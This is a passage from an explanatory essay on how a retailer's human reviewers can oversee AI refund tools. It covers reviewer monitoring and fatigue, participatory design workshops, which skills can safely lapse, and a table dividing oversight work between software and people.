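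Mitchell and colleagues propose other measurements, such as whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or whether a reviewer stops asking for more information when the stakes rise. They acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that an employer could reuse the data to evaluate staff. Reviewers may also change how they work to improve their scores. A reviewer who knows that the system times her can leave a record open while she makes tea, and one who fears missing a planted error can reject every doubtful case. The retailer could reduce both problems by reporting only team results to managers and letting each reviewer see her own. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or more training.

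Limiting reviewers' workload doesn't require monitoring them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforcing breaks and dividing long tasks into shifts among several people. They also suggest grouping related actions so one person can review them together. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not make the experts follow wrong advice more often, but when they did follow it under time pressure, their estimates seemed to be further off. Counting reviewers' mistakes may therefore miss the harm of rushing them.

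Breaks will do little good if the retailer still rewards speed. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI output quickly instead of examining it. Mitchell and colleagues would remove such targets and bar anyone who benefits from an approval from giving it. The drawback is that the retailer must either employ more reviewers or leave more cases to software.

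### A say in how the work is done

A well-rested, well-trained reviewer may still have no influence over which cases she sees or what counts as a bad refund. To change that, the organiser has to share decisions about the work. Participatory design, in which a system's future users help design it, grew out of Scandinavian projects in the 1970s and 1980s, where trade unions and researchers worked together to give workers influence over the computer systems their employers were introducing. In the UTOPIA project, for example, newspaper workers and computer scientists used simple mock-ups to design page-layout tools that would draw on the workers' skill.

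Faas and colleagues also used paper mock-ups, in workshops where people checked an AI's marking of student tests. After doing the task, the 12 participants designed the screen they would have liked. They had kept slipping back into marking every test themselves, and one said the layout of the answers had brought back old habits. To make the overseer's role clearer, two groups left out the buttons for accepting or rejecting each test, and one of the two also separated finding errors from fixing them. All four groups added ways to sort or group the answers so that an overseer could, for example, start with students just below the pass mark. One participant suggested showing the AI's general marking policy instead of its individual marks, which would let overseers question the standard as well as how it was applied.

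Faas and colleagues then compared these ideas with SMART, a model of what makes work good for the people who do it. In this model, good work is stimulating, allows mastery (people know what their task is and how well they are doing it), gives autonomy, involves contact with others and makes tolerable demands. From this they derived twelve points for designers to consider, such as whether an overseer can choose her own method and whether she can see what her corrections achieved. The points can conflict. For example, participants chose to give up some freedom to correct marks because doing so made their role clearer, and a screen that shows an overseer how many cases she has not checked may overwhelm her.

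These workshops were much more modest than the Scandinavian projects. The participants were students and researchers who had marked tests before, no employer was involved, and nobody measured whether the new screens would help people find more errors. Some of the participants' requests might make oversight worse. For example, two groups wanted the AI to have a human or animal character, which Faas and colleagues warn could increase bias or reliance on it. The retailer should therefore test its reviewers' designs with planted errors, as it would test a vendor's.

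Gaube and colleagues propose a template for workshops and design reviews that could help reviewers see the whole process. It covers who oversees what, what information they receive and what they can do about a problem. When Gaube and colleagues filled it in for a hiring system, they found that two people were both formally responsible for oversight, so each might leave a problem to the other. At the retailer, the same exercise might reveal that nobody examines the records the selection tool leaves out.

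The reviewers would gain more from being able to fix the problems they find. They could meet once a month to go through cases where the tools did badly, and have the authority to rewrite the summarising tool's instructions or the list of suspicious signs. For changes that affect the whole company, the head of operations could keep the final decision but have to give a reason when he refuses. This right to repair a faulty rule is what makes a procedure enabling. Reviewing cases and changing rules takes working time, and reviewers may disagree or prefer rules that make their day easier, but they gain no control if they can only make suggestions.

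### When a skill can go

This practice costs money, and some skills may not be worth maintaining. The reviewers once knew how to search the payments database by hand. If software now fetches the right entry every time, and somebody repeats a few searches as a check, the retailer loses little when the reviewers forget how. They could spend the practice time investigating new kinds of fraud instead.

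The stronger argument for letting skills go is that an automated check may be better than a human one. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI alone scored 87% according to the detailed results and 90% according to the summary, at least as well as the doctors who used it. The AI in *Who Goes First?* was right about 94% of findings, more than either group of radiologists. According to *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, people with an algorithm's help usually do better than people alone but worse than the algorithm alone. In such cases a human check can add mistakes as well as cost, and keeping up the skill for it may be a waste.

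*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes an exception in which an algorithm's recommendations about defendants awaiting trial were wrong more often than the judges' own decisions, and harsher than necessary. Overall accuracy can also hide the errors that matter. The X-ray AI missed 18% of the findings present, about the same as the radiologists (16–17%), but it missed fewer of the critical ones. A retailer that cares mainly about missed fraud should compare missed cases rather than overall accuracy.

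These comparisons also depended on human experts. A majority vote of radiologists decided which findings the X-rays contained, and doctors graded the answers in the diagnostic trial. If all the experts lost the skill, nobody could supply the correct answers for testing the next version of the AI. Some radiologists, though not all, must therefore remain excellent at reading X-rays without help. It may be enough for the retailer to keep two of its five reviewers fully practised and replace them when they leave.

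A skill is therefore a good candidate to let go if the organisation can check the result without it, or could relearn it before a failure did much harm. Searching the database easily meets this standard, but reading full records doesn't, because the summaries can only be checked against the records and a newcomer might need months to learn to read records well.

### What the retailer's reviewers should keep

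The retailer can hand over a large part of every step of its oversight, but it should not hand over any step completely.

| Step | What AI or other software can do | What the reviewers should keep |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | Find cases on which reviewers disagree | Deciding what is unacceptable, and changing the criteria |
| Choosing cases | Rank most of the records | Picking some at random, some from complaints and some on a hunch |
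| Gathering evidence | Fetch payment entries and summarise routine cases | Reading two full records each per day |
| Judging the case | Check every refund for an identity check and the payment limit | Judging those full records before seeing the tool's verdict, and settling unusual cases |
| Deciding what to do | Block a payment that has no identity check | Overruling the tools and having the agent stopped |

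The reviewers should stay in charge of the standard because they are likely to be the first to see a case it doesn't cover. They don't need to confirm that every refund had an identity check, since a simple program can do that for all 10,000 refunds a week. If the agent's record might be false, the program should use the identity system's records instead.

Reviewers can protect themselves against a gap in the selection tool by choosing some of their own cases, but a random sample alone isn't enough. The five reviewers would read 50 full records a week. If they picked 20 of these at random from the 9,800 that the tool passes over, which include ten bad refunds, they would find about one bad refund a year. They also need to follow up complaints and hunches, which can lead them to a particular kind of mistake much faster.

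If the retailer can adopt only one of these safeguards, it should probably have reviewers judge full records before they see a verdict. That half hour gives a reviewer practice, shows how well she does without help and tests whether the summary was accurate. She also needs the authority to act on what she finds. Otherwise she may discover in March that the summaries leave out identity checks and still be working from the same summaries in June.
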